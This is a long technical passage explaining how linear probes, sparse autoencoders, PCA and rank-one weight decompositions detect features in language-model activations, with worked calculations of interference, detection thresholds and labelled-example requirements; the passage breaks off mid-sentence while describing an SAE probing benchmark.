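# Which Features Linear Probes, Sparse Autoencoders and Low-Rank Decompositions Can Detect

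## What it means to detect a feature in a neural network

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned by examining the numbers they compute between input and output. Much of this work searches for features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a bridge", that a network represents in those numbers. Every existing method for finding features misses some. Whether a method misses a feature depends on how strongly the network represents it, how often it occurs and how many other features share the same space. To describe this precisely, we need a model of how a network stores features and a definition of a miss.

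### Activations as sums of directions

Most of this research studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of *d* numbers for each token. This list is called the activation vector, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total that the layers share.

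A vector that grows by addition invites a description as a sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the one that much later work has adopted. Every feature has a fixed direction in the space, and the activation vector *h* is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that token:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_M w_M$$

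Here *M* is the number of features, $w_i$ is the direction of feature *i* (a vector of length 1), and $x_i$ is its strength, which is zero where the feature is absent. For a token in a French sentence about a bridge, the sum includes the French direction times its strength, the bridge direction times its strength, and a similar term for each other feature that is present. The formula describes only the last step, in which the features are summed to give the vector. Computing the features themselves may be complicated, and the network may need many layers to determine whether a sentence is French.

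A feature is hard to define. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two. Defining it as a property that people can understand is too narrow, because a network may represent something that nobody has a word for. Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined features as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a structure in activation space must predict the concept and changing that structure must change the network's behaviour. Detection concerns only prediction, so finding out whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention.

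The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version because simple linear methods succeed on many concepts in many models, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. The limits derived from the sum above hold only to the extent that this approximation does.

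### Size, frequency and superposition

The size *s* of a feature is how strongly the network writes it into the activation vector when it is present. Its frequency *p* is the share of tokens on which it is present. In a collection of English web pages, "this text is in English" is true of nearly every token, while "this refers to the Golden Gate Bridge" is rarely true. Most features seem to be rare: as Elhage and colleagues point out, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and are not part of a clause describing music. The average value of *k*, the number of features active at once, is the sum of all the frequencies, so *k* is small next to *M*.

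A space with *d* dimensions has at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than *d* features is in superposition, and some of its feature directions must overlap. The overlaps can be slight, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *d*, but they still cause errors, called interference. For example, measuring how far an activation vector points along the bridge direction gives the strength of the bridge feature plus a little of every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with the bridge direction.

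Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this tradeoff by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom present at the same time, so they can share dimensions with little interference.

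That experiment used artificial data, and nobody has shown as directly that large language models do the same. The usual evidence that they do is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and they call superposition in large models a hypothesis. The toy network also shows that a search can fail because the network never stored the feature. Three of its five features had size zero in the first setting, so no method could have detected them there.

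### What each method takes in and returns

A linear probe is fitted to activation vectors from *n* tokens or inputs, each labeled by whether one named property holds. Fitting the probe yields *d* weights and an offset. To apply it, one multiplies each number in a new activation vector by its weight, adds up the products and the offset, and counts the feature as present if the total is above zero. A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to name. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights, so a good probe does not show that the trained network uses the property.

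Principal component analysis (PCA) takes unlabeled activation vectors and returns the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on, with the amount of variance along each. In an early use mentioned by Barez and colleagues, Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow them word by word through a sentence. PCA returns at most *d* directions, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the layer. If the layer represents more than *d* features, PCA cannot give each feature its own direction, and even a feature that dominates the variance may not align with a component.

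Rank-one weight decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into rank-one pieces that add up to the original weights, chosen so that only a few of them matter on any one input. A weight matrix turns one vector into another. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind, because its output always lies along one direction, scaled by how far the input points along another. The method requires running inputs through the network, but the inputs don't need labels. In its largest demonstration so far, described by Shi and colleagues, researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They split about 28 million of those parameters into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. Each piece is part of the network's computation, and identifying it with a feature takes further work.

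A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first, again without labels. It has *m* units, called latents, usually many more than *d*. The encoder computes each latent's value as a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries plus an offset, and sets negative results to zero. A latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the products to reconstruct the activation vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents, so that only a few latents fire on any one token.

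In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. Researchers interpret a latent after training by reading the texts on which it fires. One latent fired most strongly on passages that were almost all about the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but a given latent may not match anything the network represents. The size of the dictionary also does not show how many features the network has, because the researcher chooses *m* before training.

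Settings such as the share of variance kept in PCA, or the sparsity and dictionary size of an SAE, determine how fine a feature a method can detect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes these settings as cut-offs that the tool imposes on the network. A detection threshold gives a way to measure the resulting limit. It is the smallest size or frequency at which a method finds a feature, given a stated error rate and amount of data.

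### Two kinds of miss, two kinds of recovery

A method can miss a feature entirely, because it has learned no detector for it, or detect it only some of the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the fuller, reissued text of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, reports that the model could list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. Several broader latents can still identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

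A missed activation occurs when a feature is present and has a detector, but the detector does not fire. A probe misses when its total lands just below zero. SAEs can also miss activations through absorption, where a general latent does not fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for bridges and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the specific latent's direction already includes the part that means "bridge", firing both does not improve the training objective, so the bridge latent may not fire on the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who read only the texts on which the bridge latent fires would still reasonably describe it as a bridge detector.

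Success can also mean either direction recovery, which is finding the feature's direction, or activation recovery, which is firing on the same inputs as the feature. The usual measure of direction recovery is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Either kind of recovery can occur without the other. A probe's best weights often tilt away from the feature's direction to avoid interference from neighbouring features, so the probe can fire on the right inputs while pointing in a different direction. Conversely, a latent can have the right direction but an offset so strict that it hardly ever fires. Shi and colleagues cite a test on artificial data in which an SAE recovered directions best at one sparsity setting and activations best at another. Only artificial data allow a full check of directions, because the true directions in a real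 network are unknown.

### Recall, precision and F1

Activation recovery comes down to counting. Take a feature that is present on 1 token in 100,000, and an invented detector for it, run over ten million tokens:

| | Detector fires | Detector silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Feature absent | 30 | 9,999,870 | 9,999,900 |

Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the detector fires, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The other 40 are missed activations. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 60 out of 90, or 0.67. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.63, and is high only if both are high. Accuracy is useless for a feature this rare, because a detector that never fired would be right on 99.999 percent of tokens, and the detector in the table is right on only slightly more.

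Rarity also means that even a low false-alarm rate can greatly reduce precision. The detector above fires wrongly on about 3 tokens in a million. If that rate rose to 1 in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and the same 60 correct firings, and its precision would drop to 6 percent.

Such a table leaves out any feature the dictionary has no latent for, because there are no firings to count. Average recall over the dictionary's latents therefore overstates how much the dictionary detects. If it has latents for 60 percent of a set of equally common features, and each of those latents has a recall of 0.60, it detects 36 percent of the features' occurrences.

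### An idealised layer to calculate with

The limits of the different methods are easiest to compare on one imaginary layer. The layer has *d* = 4,096 dimensions, the width of some mid-sized open-weight language models. It represents *M* = 1,000,000 features, with *k* = 100 of them active on each token. Each feature has a random direction, and every active feature has size 1. The feature to be detected is active on 1 token in 100,000. The values of *M* and *k* are guesses, but they are of the same order as the size of the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and its number of active latents.

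The layer has about 244 features for every dimension, so it is deep in superposition. The average feature is present on 1 token in 10,000 (*k*/*M*), and the target is ten times rarer, so collecting 100 examples of it takes about ten million tokens. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√*d*, which is 1/64, or about 0.016. Arranging the directions more carefully would hardly reduce the average overlap, because a lower bound on total overlap from Shi and colleagues gives practically the same average for these numbers. An activation vector is the sum of 100 nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its length is about 10. When the target is present, it supplies about 1 percent of the squared length, and the other 99 active features supply the rest.

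Real activations are less uniform than this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* speculates that concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common. The millionth feature would then be a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth. Size may also vary with frequency. In the small trained networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), features ended up with a size near 1 or near 0, and the more frequent ones tended to be larger. Assuming that every active feature has size 1 is therefore a fair simplification for those networks, but it is less suitable for rare features, which a real network may never have stored.

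Directions are not random either. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, latents with similar meanings tend to have similar directions. For example, the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Related features also tend to occur together, which can make interference worse than the random layer suggests. Interference can also be milder, because features that never occur together can have opposite directions and barely interfere.

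Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle within a plane of the activation space. Editing the plane changed the models' answers on two tasks. Such a feature has an angle as well as a strength, so no single term in the sum of directions can represent it. This interpretation is disputed because a circle can also appear when a layer compresses several ordinary features that tend to occur together.

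## How interference between features limits a linear probe

A linear probe can miss a feature because it was trained on too few labelled examples to learn good weights, or because other features interfere with its output. With unlimited labels, fitting would always find the best weights, and the remaining errors would come from how features are arranged in the layer.

### Reading one feature out of a sum

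The simplest probe for feature *i* uses the feature's own direction $w_i$ as its weights. Applied to the activation vector *h*, they give

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle$$

The first term is the feature's strength, because a vector of length 1 has an overlap of 1 with itself. The second term is the interference. Shi and colleagues allow a third term for noise or anything else in the vector that no feature explains. The idealised layer has no noise, so all of the error comes from interference.

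The size of the interference error can be estimated by assuming that feature directions are random. Suppose the target direction is one of *d* perpendicular axes. The squared overlaps of any other unit vector with those axes add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared overlap averages 1/*d*. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the overlap with the target has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. When *k* other features of size 1 are active, the variances add, and the total error has a variance of about *k*/*d*. For 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the variance is 0.0244 and the standard deviation is 0.156.

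The interference is a sum of many small independent terms, so it closely follows a bell curve. The probe's readings scatter around 0 when the target feature is absent and around its size *s* when it is present, with a standard deviation of 0.156 in both cases. A feature of size 1 is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, so the two curves hardly overlap. A feature of size 0.1 is only 0.64 standard deviations above zero. With a cut-off halfway, at 0.05, the probe would detect 63 percent of its occurrences and also fire on 37 percent of the tokens without it.

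These figures depend on the bell curve holding far from its centre, where false alarms occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested this by simulation, with 2 to 24 active features out of 512 to 4,096, in 64 to 512 dimensions, and 40,000 trials for each combination. A trial failed if any feature's reading was off by more than a set tolerance. As failures became rarer, their measured rate converged on the rate the bell curve predicts. The lowest failure rate the test could resolve was 0.25 percent, which over 4,096 features is less than one error per million readings.

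If the active features differ in size, the variance of the interference is the sum of their squared sizes divided by *d*. That sum is roughly the squared length of the activation vector, so the standard deviation is about the vector's length divided by √*d*. A single feature of size 10 adds as much variance as a hundred features of size 1. Many transformers rescale the activation vector to a fixed length before a layer processes it. Vompa points out that this doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, because it scales both by the same factor.

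### What rarity adds

In the idealised layer, the target feature is present on 1 token in 100,000. If its probe also fired wrongly on 1 token in 100,000, about half of its firings would be false even if it detected every occurrence of the feature. A false-alarm rate that low requires a cut-off 4.26 standard deviations above zero, which is a reading of 0.67. A feature of size 0.67 gives a reading above the cut-off half the time. The table gives the same calculation for other false-alarm rates.

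| False-alarm rate | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Size caught half the time | Size caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The threshold rises slowly as a feature gets rarer. A feature that is ten thousand times rarer requires a false-alarm rate ten thousand times lower, but it only has to be about twice as large. The number of active features matters more because the threshold grows with its square root. With 400 active features instead of 100, every size in the table would double. Quadrupling the width of the layer would halve the sizes.

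At a cut-off of 0.67, the probe detects 98 percent of the occurrences of a feature of size 1, with a precision of about 50 percent. Raising the cut-off to 0.74 lowers recall to 95 percent and raises precision to 90 percent, for an F1 of 0.93. So geometry alone does not prevent a probe from detecting a rare feature of ordinary size in this layer. A probe can't usefully detect a feature of size 0.1, because at the cut-off of 0.67 it would fire on only about one occurrence in 7,000.

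The threshold is easier to apply to a real layer when expressed as a share of the activation vector's squared length. A feature of size 0.67 supplies 0.44 percent of that squared length when it is present. If the rest of the vector behaves like random interference, a feature must supply a share equal to the squared cut-off (4.26² = 18.2) divided by *d* to be detected half the time.

A probe's measured performance also depends on how it is scored. Suppose a researcher uses the probe to estimate the feature's strength on every token, and scores the estimate by the share of variance it explains. According to Shi and colleagues, when all features vary equally and independently, a linear readout can explain at most a share *d*/*M* of the variance, averaged over the features. In the idealised layer, that is 0.4 percent. The average feature is absent on 9,999 tokens out of 10,000, and interference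 counts as error on all of them. A cut-off discards the small readings that interference produces, so the same weights can explain almost none of the variance and still detect the feature reliably.

Shi and colleagues show the same thing in a one-dimensional layer where two features point in opposite directions. The best linear estimate explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero is wrong only when both features are present. They conclude that a low linear probe score does not show that a feature is absent from the layer.

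### Representation and accessibility

The calculation so far concerns one probe on typical tokens. A stricter requirement is that every feature be readable on every possible input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions this takes. They distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as one claim. Linear representation, which the idealised layer assumes, means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe, a vector $b_i$, whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within a tolerance ε. Garg and colleagues show that accessibility can require many more dimensions than representation, although Elhage and colleagues had written that linear representation makes features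 linearly accessible.

They consider inputs on which at most *k* of the *M* features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and require all *M* readings to be accurate to within ε on every such input. They prove that a width proportional to *k*² log *M* is enough. To do so, they draw a random direction for each feature and use the same direction as its probe. In a wide enough layer, every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*, so the total interference on any reading from at most *k* active features is less than ε. Because the required width grows only with the logarithm of *M*, the number of features a layer can store for a fixed *k* grows exponentially with its width.

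They also prove that the width must be at least proportional to (*k*²/log *k*) log(*M*/*k*), so no arrangement does much better. A probe need not point along its feature, so features may overlap each other heavily as long as each probe overlaps little with the features it does not target. Showing that some of so many feature directions must overlap is therefore not enough to prove the bound.

Garg and colleagues arrange these overlaps in a square table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, where the diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table is the product of two matrices that are only *d* wide, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most *d*. Noga Alon published a proof in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if *d* is too low, every sufficiently large group of features must have some large entries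 off the diagonal. For a million features with 100 active, the proof uses groups of about 2,500, and each would contain a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/*k*.

One such pair per group is not enough, because the proof needs many features that interfere with the same probe. Turán's theorem limits how many links a network of points can have without containing a fully linked group of a given size. Here it implies that some probe has at least 2*k* strong interferers, which is 200 in the example. At least half of them push the probe's reading in the same direction. An input that activates only 100 interferers that push the same way moves the reading by more than ε, even though the feature the probe is meant to detect is absent.

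Adding an offset and a nonlinear cut-off to each probe does not help. Garg and colleagues prove the same growth rate for deciding whether each feature is present, and for any probe that passes its weighted sum through an increasing function. The encoder of an ordinary SAE has this form, so the limit applies to it too.

### The standard set by nonlinear decoding

The limit comes from reading each feature with fixed weights. A procedure that works out the active features jointly for each input can do better. The benchmark for such procedures comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. In the mid-2000s, Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed how to recover a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a small number of weighted sums. Applied here, the decoder finds the list of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation vector and has the smallest sum of absolute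 values. For suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers every combination of *k* active features exactly when the width is proportional to *k* log(*M*/*k*).

For a million features with 100 active, *k* log(*M*/*k*) is about 920 and (*k*²/log *k*) log(*M*/*k*) is 20,000, using natural logarithms and setting all constants to one. The idealised layer, with 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two. These figures only illustrate the scaling, because the constant in the lower bound is unknown and, at these values, the theorem applies only for a tolerance above 2.24, more than twice the strength of any feature. With its actual constants and a tolerance of 0.5, the upper bound is about 2.6 million dimensions, more than enough to give each feature its own. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in inputs with far fewer active features, where *k* is of the order of log *M*, or about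 14 for a million features.

Nonlinear decoding also has limits. Shi and colleagues describe three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions are spread as widely as possible, but they add up to zero, so an input on which all three features are equally active produces the same vector as an input on which none is. No decoder can distinguish these inputs. The classical results also assume that the feature directions are known, and for a trained network they are not.

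SAEs with an iterative encoder are meant to get part of the benefit with learned directions. Vompa compared several on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing each 32 active latents. Replacing the model's activations with the output of a standard SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was only 0.041 for an SAE that picks the strongest latent, subtracts its contribution from the vector and repeats this 32 times. Another iterative SAE, which adjusts all its latents together at each step, did worse than the standard SAE when given 16 steps. Vompa's explanation is that a few activations in language models are very large, so removing those first removes most of the interference. Prediction loss measures how well the whole vector was rebuilt, so a lower loss does not show that any particular small feature was found.

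### Typical inputs and worst cases

The gap between *k*² and *k* arises because interference from different features can either add up or mostly cancel. In the idealised layer, a typical overlap is about 0.016. If 100 active features all push a reading the same way, the error is 100 times that, or 1.6. If their signs are random, most of the interference cancels and the error is about √100 times the overlap, or 0.16. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires a width of about *k*²/ε² if the features all push the same way, and about *k*/ε² if their signs are random.

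A guarantee for every input has to cover inputs where interference from the active features adds up instead of cancelling, including those that activate the features overlapping most with the target. Among a million random directions, the 100 that overlap most with the target each overlap by about 0.06. An input that activated exactly those 100 would give a reading of about 6.2 for an absent feature. If features are active independently of each other, such an input will in practice never occur.

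Vompa's theorem gives up the guarantee for every input. It fixes one set of active features, chosen without regard to the directions, and asks how likely the readings are to be wrong when the directions are random. Without noise, all *M* readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

The proof uses the variance of *k*/*d* derived above to bound the chance that the interference on one feature exceeds ε, then multiplies this bound by the number of features. The required width is therefore proportional to *k* log *M*, almost the same growth as for nonlinear decoding. Noise also counts toward the tolerance ε. If it is independent of the interference, the two variances add, so a noisier layer must be wider to reach the same accuracy.

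With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for a million features with 100 active. The idealised layer has only 4,096, so some of the readings on each token will be wrong. If a million probes all used a cut-off of 0.5, about 690 absent features and nearly all of the 100 present ones would cross it on an average token. At a cut-off of 0.67, about 10 absent features and 98 present ones would cross it. Most of the errors are false alarms because absent features outnumber present ones by ten thousand to one, and Vompa's proof treats the two kinds of error separately for this reason. The 4,096 dimensions are enough to read most features correctly on most tokens, but far too few to read every feature correctly on a given token.

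The theorem depends on random directions unrelated to which features are active together, and Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, provide some evidence on the geometry. They retrained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B, penalising overlap between its decoder directions to different degrees. The overlap was largest without a penalty and fell steadily as the penalty rose. They concluded that learned directions do not become nearly orthogonal by themselves. They also fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, and it kept its accuracy on a test of school mathematics. They compared only different penalties, so the results do not show whether the unpenalised directions overlap more than random ones would. The directions are also those of SAE latents, which may differ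 from those of the network's features.

### Why a probe may point away from its feature

If two features overlap, the best probe for one of them usually avoids picking up the other. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat direction picks up 0.6 of the happy feature. The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for cat and 0 for happy, so they read the cat feature with no interference from happy, although their cosine similarity with the cat direction is only 0.8. Garg and colleagues use a pair like this to explain why the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE latent often differ. In their terms, a feature has a representation vector, which the network adds to the activations, and a probe vector, which reads it back.

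A probe has only *d* weights, so it can cancel only a limited number of other features, and it loses some signal with each one. In the idealised layer, cancelling 2,000 of the million features would remove 0.2 percent of the interference but more than a quarter of the signal. Reading along the feature's own direction is therefore close to the best any linear probe can do there, so the thresholds in the table also hold for fitted probes.

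If some features are much more common than others, a probe can detect a feature better by not pointing exactly along it. Suppose that on every token 50 of the 100 active features come from the same 1,000 common ones. A probe orthogonal to those 1,000 directions has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the feature it detects, so it keeps 87 percent of the signal, but it halves the variance of the interference. The signal from a feature of size 1 is then 7.9 times the standard deviation of the interference, compared with 6.4 times for a probe along the feature's own direction.

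Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case, where each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature while all the features point in almost the same direction. They add one long vector to every feature and another, almost perpendicular to the first, to every probe. These shared vectors largely determine the directions of the features and probes but hardly affect the readings. The construction requires long vectors, because if all the features and probes have a length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must be close to its feature.

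The same tilt appears in work on detecting whether a model represents a statement as true. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws on Marks and Tegmark's observation that when a feature such as truth is correlated with other features, a probe trained to classify will not find the truth direction. In the paper's idealised two-dimensional picture, the boundary between true and false statements is perpendicular to the truth direction only if the other feature doesn't interfere. Otherwise the boundary tilts, and so do the probe's weights. The tilt improves detection, but it is a mistake to use the weights as the truth direction by adding them to the activations to make the model treat a statement as true.

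### Correlated features

In the random layer, the other features are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, but related features can all push it the same way. Suppose the features for five places near the Golden Gate Bridge, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, each overlap with the bridge direction by 0.2, and a page of a travel guide mentions all five places but not the bridge. Together they add 1.0 to the reading, as much as the bridge itself would, so a cut-off cannot separate this page from one that mentions only the bridge.

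A fitted probe can reduce interference from the five neighbouring features by tilting away from their directions. If those directions are at right angles to one another, the tilted probe loses about a tenth of the signal, and the bridge still stands out by 5.7 standard deviations. But fitting finds this tilt only if the labelled examples include pages that mention the neighbours without the bridge. If the neighbours and the bridge always appear together, a detector of San Francisco tourism fits the labels as well as a detector of the bridge.

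Correlations between features can also help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists of which words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, occur in passages of Wikipedia text. The autoencoders had to compress each list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each word counts as a feature, so the features are known and their correlations are those of real text. With strong compression, the autoencoders gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together. The direction for "December" lay near the one for "Christmas", so a passage containing "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually correct.

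If the features' strengths vary in no more than *d* independent ways, the best purely linear autoencoder recovers all of them without error, however many there are. A feature's direction can then be short. If the "Christmas" direction has a squared length of 0.3, reading along it gives 0.3 from the word itself when it is present, and 0.7 from the words that accompany it. A weakly written feature can therefore be readable through its companions. Training can favor this arrangement because it needs a total squared length of only *d*, while keeping features separate requires every direction to have a length near 1. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the clusters of related words reappear in autoencoders wide enough to have mostly lost them.

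Real text is only approximately like this. Broad topics account for most of the correlation between features, and a probe must still detect whatever the topics do not predict despite interference. A rare feature that depends little on its topic therefore benefits least. Relying on correlations also causes errors when the usual pattern breaks. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a reader can understand only by recovering two features that seldom occur together. A probe that relies on "December" to detect "Christmas" will give too low a reading there. Vompa also cites an experiment in which linear probes and SAEs failed on new combinations of features.

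## How many labelled examples a linear probe needs

The thresholds for interference apply to a probe that already has the best weights. In practice the researcher estimates the weights from labelled examples, and with too few examples the estimated direction is mostly noise.

### Estimating a direction from examples

The simplest way to fit a probe's *d* weights is to average the activation vectors of the positive examples, where the feature is present, and subtract the average of the negative ones. In the idealised layer, each positive example is the feature's own vector, $s\,w$, plus the sum of about 100 other active features, which has a squared length of about *k*. Averaging leaves the feature's vector unchanged because it is the same in every positive example. The other features vary between examples, so averaging $n_+$ positives shrinks the squared length of that random part to $k/n_+$.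 The subtraction removes anything the other features contribute on average, because the negatives contain it too.

Negatives are so plentiful that their average has almost no error. The difference of the two averages is therefore the feature's vector plus an error of squared length $k/n_+$, and in 4,096 dimensions the two are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the difference is $s^2 + k/n_+$. The squared cosine similarity with the true direction is the feature's share of that:

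$$\cos^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + k/n_+}$$

For the idealised layer's target feature, 10 positives give a cosine of 0.30 and 100 positives, from about ten million labelled tokens, give 0.71.

A probe with a cosine of 0.30 picks up 30 percent of the feature's signal and as much interference as before. The table shows the effect on recall when the cut-off allows false alarms on 1 token in 100,000. It also gives the AUC, a common score for probes, which is the chance that a random positive gets a higher reading than a random negative and is 0.5 for guessing.

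| Positives | Tokens to label | Cosine | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 30 | 3 million | 0.48 | 0.985 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.71 | 0.999 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 0.95 | above 0.9999 | 97% |

With 30 positive examples, the probe ranks a positive above a negative 98.5 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.985) but misses seven in eight occurrences of the feature, so an AUC near 1 is weak evidence that a probe can find a rare feature.

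A cosine of 0.71 requires $k/s^2$ positives. A feature of size 0.5 needs 400. One of size 0.1 needs 10,000, or a billion labelled tokens, and interference would hide it anyway. If negatives are as scarce as positives, their average adds an error of the same size, so for a feature of size 1, 100 of each give a cosine of 0.58 instead of 0.71. With a few thousand negatives the loss is negligible, so the accuracy depends on the number of examples in the rarer class.

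Researchers rarely label ten million random tokens. Instead, they write positive examples or search for them, which takes less work but introduces a different error. If every positive is a question and every negative is a statement, the difference between the two averages includes the direction for questions at full strength, and adding more examples of the same kind will not remove it.

### Uneven variance and regularisation

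The formula assumes that interference is spread evenly over all directions, but in real layers a few directions vary far more than the rest. Suppose one direction unrelated to the feature has a variance of 100, equal to the total variance of the interference in the idealised layer. With 100 positive examples, the error along that direction is typically about 1, the same as the feature's size. After rescaling to length 1, the probe has a weight of about 0.58 on both the feature and the unrelated direction. On a new token, the feature adds 0.58 to the reading, while the unrelated direction adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.8. This noise makes the probe useless, although ignoring that one direction would lose almost none of the signal.

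The standard correction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference of averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix to give less weight to directions that vary a lot. Estimating the covariance takes many activation vectors but no labels. When a thousand common features cause half of the interference, the correction roughly halves the number of positive examples needed.

Most researchers fit probes by logistic regression, which searches for the weights that make the labels most probable. With *d* = 4,096 and no more than 4,097 examples, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. A penalty on large weights, called regularisation, determines which of these perfect fits is chosen. A very strong penalty on the squared weights gives the same direction as the difference of averages. A weaker one lets the probe give less weight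 to noisy directions, but these must be identified from the labelled examples. A penalty on the absolute values sets most weights to exactly zero, which works well if only a few of the inputs matter. That is unlikely for the raw entries of an activation vector but more plausible for the latents of an SAE.

### Probes built on SAE latents

An SAE could reduce the need for labels because its dictionary is learned from unlabelled text. Suppose a dictionary has a million latents that each fire on about 1 token in 10,000, and one of them fires on 60 percent of the target feature's occurrences. Among ten labelled positives, that latent typically fires on six. The chance that at least one unrelated latent fires on three or more of the ten is about 1 in 8,000. If the dictionary has such a latent, ten labels would therefore be enough to find a detector with 60 percent recall, while the difference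 of averages needs 100 labels to reach the same recall.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether real dictionaries give this advantage. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a tweet expresses happiness, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took the activation vector of each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google. Their SAE probes used published dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

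They compared the SAE probes with five baselines on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, an ensemble of small decision trees, and a small neural network. For each dataset they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes as an option.

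With up to 1,024 examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected little here, because plentiful data leaves no gap for the dictionary to fill, so they made the task harder in four ways:

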